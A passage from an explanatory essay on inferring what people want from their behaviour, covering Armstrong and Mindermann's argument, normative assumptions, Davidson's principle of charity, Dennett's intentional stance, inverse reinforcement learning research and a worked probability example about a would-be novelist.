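Any explanation that fits the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so a program that encodes the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates only the behaviour. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that, such as that she wants nothing and just does what she does, or that in every situation she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds.

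A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour also has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which takes a lot of detail. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A program that described what those buyers wanted would have to specify the size of this effect for each product. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the reasonable one. It also can't separate the reasonable explanation from its opposite, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

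Parts of this argument are less secure than others. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs cover only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Their claim that reasonable explanations are complex is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple theory of rationality. But the argument about minus signs depends on very little of this, and it is enough to show that the friend can't work out whether to bring cake by looking for the simplest explanation.

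Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they want when the decision alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and must either match Bob's bet or fold. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. She matches the bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

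Nobody can inspect a person's reasoning like that. Alice's friends would instead watch what she does when she knows which cards Bob has. This is a good test, but it works only if Alice usually acts in ways that get her what she wants.

### The missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points "normative assumptions". These assumptions cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Most people would never think to state this.

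The dieter's friend needs an assumption about how often people do what they prefer. Suppose he starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer cake or being thin. He also thinks there is an 80% chance that she does what she prefers, a 15% chance that she eats cake from habit, and a 5% chance that she does the opposite of what she prefers. Then

P(eats cake, if she prefers cake) = 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95

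P(eats cake, if she prefers to be thin) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

The likelihood ratio is 4.75, so seeing her eat cake raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 83%. But if he thinks that dieters often give in, he might lower the chance that she does what she prefers from 80% to 50% and raise the chance that she does the opposite from 5% to 35%. The ratio then falls to 1.3. If he thinks the two are equally likely, the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing from seeing her eat cake. Watching her eat it on a hundred evenings would add no information, because each of these ways of choosing gives the same result every evening.

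Bryan Caplan and Scott Alexander can agree about everything a drinker does and still disagree about what he wants. Caplan, like the revealed preference theorists, assumes that people nearly always do what they prefer when they can, and the drinker's behaviour can't disprove that assumption.

### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson faced a similar problem in the study of language. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language has to work out both what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and can't observe either separately. The problem also arises between people who share a language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admiringly calls it a "yawl". He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

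Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which he set out in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and later extended to wants. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. If a speaker with good eyesight and a clear view seems to call something by the wrong name, the interpreter should conclude that he uses the word differently.

Davidson thought that a person could count as having beliefs and wants only if these mostly made sense together and made sense of what the person did. He therefore saw charity as a requirement for interpreting anyone, not as a courtesy or a guess that might turn out to be wrong. On this view, the perverse woman is impossible rather than just unlikely, because "she wants to be thin" would mean nothing if everything she ever did worked against being thin.

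This is a good answer to the case of someone who defeats all her own aims, but the ordinary dieter defeats only one, once a day. A charitable interpretation should consider the rest of her life, because judged by the cake alone, eating it would count as a success and we would conclude that she wants it. Suppose she throws away the leftover cake every morning, pays for a gym and weighs herself on Sundays. If she wants cake more than she wants to keep to her diet, her evenings make sense but all these other efforts are pointless. Her friend would do better to attribute one recurring failure to her. But the principle of charity doesn't specify how many failures are too many, and in a closer case two charitable friends could reach different conclusions.

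According to Davidson, interpreting a person charitably reveals her real preferences, because her wants are nothing more than what a fully informed interpreter would attribute to her. He accepted that several interpretations might do equally well, and compared them to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That comparison works for small differences of wording, but it works badly if one interpretation implies that the friend should bring cake and the other that he shouldn't. Davidson would then have to say that there is no fact about which she prefers. This may be true if she has never made up her mind, but it is harder to believe if she lies awake regretting the cake.

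### The robot that seems to hate blue

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do, given what it ought to believe and want. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or its program, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move.

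In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Alexander describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. Anyone watching it would say that it wants to destroy blue things.

Alexander then adds a grey projector that casts a blue hologram into the room. The robot shoots at the hologram repeatedly and ignores the projector. When a lens placed over its camera turns yellow into blue, the robot starts shooting yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". We could still give it a goal that fits everything it does, such as destroying whatever looks blue through its current camera, but he thinks this would be overfitting. Saying that the dieter wants, in every situation, to do exactly what she does is overfitting in the same way.

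Such tests also help with people. If the dieter buys cake elsewhere when the baker is closed, and refuses a cake she knows to be stale, a friend can predict a lot of what she does by assuming that she wants cake. If she eats whatever is on the blue plate at nine o'clock, she is more like the robot. One of Alexander's readers suggested a test that could distinguish a robot that wants less blue in the world from one that only wants to see less of it. The second robot could find a mirror and shoot out its own camera. Similarly, a man who wants his children to be safe will want to hear about an accident, while a man who only wants not to worry may prefer not to be told.

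In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real to the extent that attributing them picks out patterns an observer would otherwise miss, so a preference can be both real and a useful description. On this view, saying that the robot wants to destroy blue things describes it poorly, because the description no longer predicts what the robot does once someone brings in a projector, and there is no further question about what the robot really wants.

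This is enough for prediction but not for deciding how to help someone, because "she wants cake" and "she wants to be thin and always fails" can predict the same behavior but call for opposite kinds of help. Dennett can rule out the second description only by assuming from the start that people are rational, since successful predictions don't distinguish the two. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that people, unlike the robot, care what they "actually want" and can be asked. Their answers aren't always right, but in the study of rental homes, choosers described their own priorities more accurately than observers who had seen every choice.

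### Inferring wants and mistakes together

If observers need assumptions about how people go wrong, they can at least make realistic ones. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that calculates how probable many combinations of wants, beliefs and biases are, given what someone did. They point out that a model could predict a smoker's behaviour very well without inferring that he wishes he could quit.

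This bias is a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close in time. In a simple version, people divide the value of a reward by one plus the number of days they must wait for it. They then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because 100/1 is 100 and 110/2 is 55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is 3.44 and 100/31 is 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their minds and take the $100.

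In the researchers' example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting shop. If Alice knows about both branches and isn't choosing almost at random, the model implies that she values the café more than doughnuts, but not much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

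Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker, Alice, knew the area and had gone to the café before, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Other judges, who weren't told this, more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop or liked the further one better. The model ranked the same kinds of explanation highest.

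In one test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. A model without the bias inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The judges' margin of error was seven percentage points, so their answers are consistent with an even split, which weakens their support for the model. Because the walker was imaginary, the answers also show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either are correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

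Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply to the model because the model restricts in advance which mistakes people can make. It allows for ignorance, temptation and random error, but not for people who seek out whatever they like least.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer can infer what a person wants more easily when the person makes mistakes than when they don't, provided the observer knows what kind of mistakes to expect.

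Suppose two sisters both care a great deal about their health. One has perfect self-control and never eats cake, however much she likes it. The other gives in, but only to cakes she really loves. A host who knows about the second sister's weakness can learn her tastes from the cakes she eats, but the first sister's refusals don't show how much she likes cake.

Chan and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. Each driver had one of four sets of priorities, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so watching them removed less than 1% of an observer's uncertainty about their priorities. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, so watching how a driver merged removed about half the uncertainty.

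Most methods for inferring what people want assume that they choose the best option apart from some random error. In simulations where people had a systematic bias instead, this assumption could leave the observer further from the truth than ignoring their behaviour altogether would have. For example, a person who plans only a little way ahead may take a small reward nearby because she never considered a large one further off, and the observer will conclude that she doesn't much want the large one. Observers who knew roughly what kind of bias to expect often did much better, even when they were wrong about its strength.

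These experiments used simulated people because testing the methods on real people would require knowing what those people wanted. Researchers could find that out only from behaviour or self-reports, which they would have to interpret with the same doubtful assumptions. Chan and colleagues could check their answers because they had chosen the simulated drivers' priorities themselves.

### Limited time and thought

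Any list of known biases will be incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends the more general assumption that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. Psychologists call this resource rationality. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. On this assumption, an observer should give more weight to what someone chose after long thought than to what she chose in a hurry.

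Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that assuming resource rationality may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. It probably deals with the perverse woman, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, so a lack of time can't explain why someone would choose the worst. But resource rationality is still an assumption that observers bring with them. It also helps less with the dieter, who has had plenty of time to think about whether to eat cake.

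*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the idea to memory. Someone who has forgotten where she last used her phone may look for it in several places that seem silly but are sensible given what she remembers. In the paper's simulations, a walker sees an object and must remember it to choose the matching end of a T-shaped maze. The method needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how quickly the walker forgot. But the researchers gave the method the walker's goal, so it inferred the walker's limits from goal and behaviour rather than inferring the goal.

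*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) deals with people who don't notice all their options. When several rankings fit someone's choices, the paper's computer program in effect applies a principle of charity, favouring explanations in which she noticed more of her options because these are closer to full rationality.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a proof that even if people choose perfectly well, their behaviour is consistent with more than one reward function. Suppose a man walks through a park to the pub every day. He may enjoy the pub and be indifferent to the park. Or he may enjoy the pub just as much, but also gain 4 units of pleasure on entering the park and lose 4 on leaving it. Everyone has to leave the park by closing time, so the gain and loss cancel, and he will always take the same route either way.

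Researchers settle such cases by fixing the value of one option in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers could always stop, and the researchers set the value of stopping at zero so that they could estimate how much readers valued each further chapter. These estimates will be wrong if some readers enjoy giving up on a book.

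Methods like this can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust report that one analysis used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Because most travellers want to reach their destination and are fairly good at doing so, the usual assumptions cause little error in this case.

But a method can always produce a number, whether or not there is a preference behind it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any behaviour that gives every option some chance can be described as maximising a reward with random error, though this reward need not be the person's own. If a woman eats cake on 80% of evenings and fruit on 20%, the standard formula is

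P(cake) = e^c / (e^c + e^f) = 0.8

where c and f are the values of cake and fruit. It follows that c − f = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. She would get the same 1.39 if she let a ten-sided die decide.

### Putting four pieces of evidence together

Observers usually have more than one kind of behaviour to go on. Suppose a friend knows that the novelist says he wants to write a novel, gives up his Saturdays for a writing class, and was visibly upset in front of his friends when he lost a notebook of ideas. The friend also knows that the novelist's wife has found drafts on an old laptop that her husband thought nobody would ever open.

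Even if each of these is some evidence that he wants to write, an observer can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both among people who want to write and among people who don't. Three of the four could have the same cause, a wish to look like a writer.

Imagine 1,000 people like him, with these chances of showing each sign:

| | Want to write (300 people) | Only want to look like writers (140) | Want neither (560) |
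|---|---|---|---|
| Say they want to write | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Take the class | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Are upset in front of friends about the notebook | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Write in secret | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The people in the middle column take the class because they value admiration more than their Saturdays. Within each column, the signs are independent.

Of the 700 people who don't want to write, 24% show any given public sign (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%). The likelihood ratio for each sign is therefore 80/24, or about 3.3. If the friend multiplies three of these ratios, he gets 37, which raises his estimate of the probability that the novelist wants to write from 30% to 94%.

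Counting people gives a very different answer of 68%. All three public signs appear in 300 × 0.8³ ≈ 154 of those who want to write, 140 × 0.8³ ≈ 72 of those who only want to look like writers, and about 1 of the rest. So 154 of the 227 people who show all three signs want to write. The true ratio for the three signs together is about 5.

The friend went wrong by treating the claim, the class and the notebook as three separate pieces of evidence, when a wish to impress people could explain all three. A man who says he wants to write because it will impress people is also likely to take the class and make a fuss about the notebook. More public signs of this sort would hardly help. They would rule out the few remaining people who want neither to write nor to impress, but the ratio of those who want to write to those who want to impress would stay at 300 to 140, so the probability that he wants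 to write could not rise above about 68%.

The secret drafts do separate those two groups. About 77 of the 154 people who want to write also write in secret, compared with about 4 of the 72 who only want to look like writers. Adding the drafts to the public signs raises the probability that someone wants to write from 68% to 96%. Alone, the drafts would raise it from 30% to 81%, more than the three public signs do together.

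Secret behavior can also have the same cause as public behavior. Some people who want to look like writers also want to think of themselves as writers, and they may write a few pages in private to keep up the belief. If half of the middle group did this, and wrote in secret as often as people who want to write, the four signs together would give only an 80% chance that the person wants to write. The friend could then check how many years the drafts span, since someone is unlikely to write in secret for ten years just to keep up a flattering belief.

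The 50% and the 5% in the table come from the observer's assumption that people who want to write are more likely to do it when nobody is looking. He can't get them from watching the novelist. An observer who believed people generally do the opposite of what they want would take the same drafts as evidence that the novelist hates writing.
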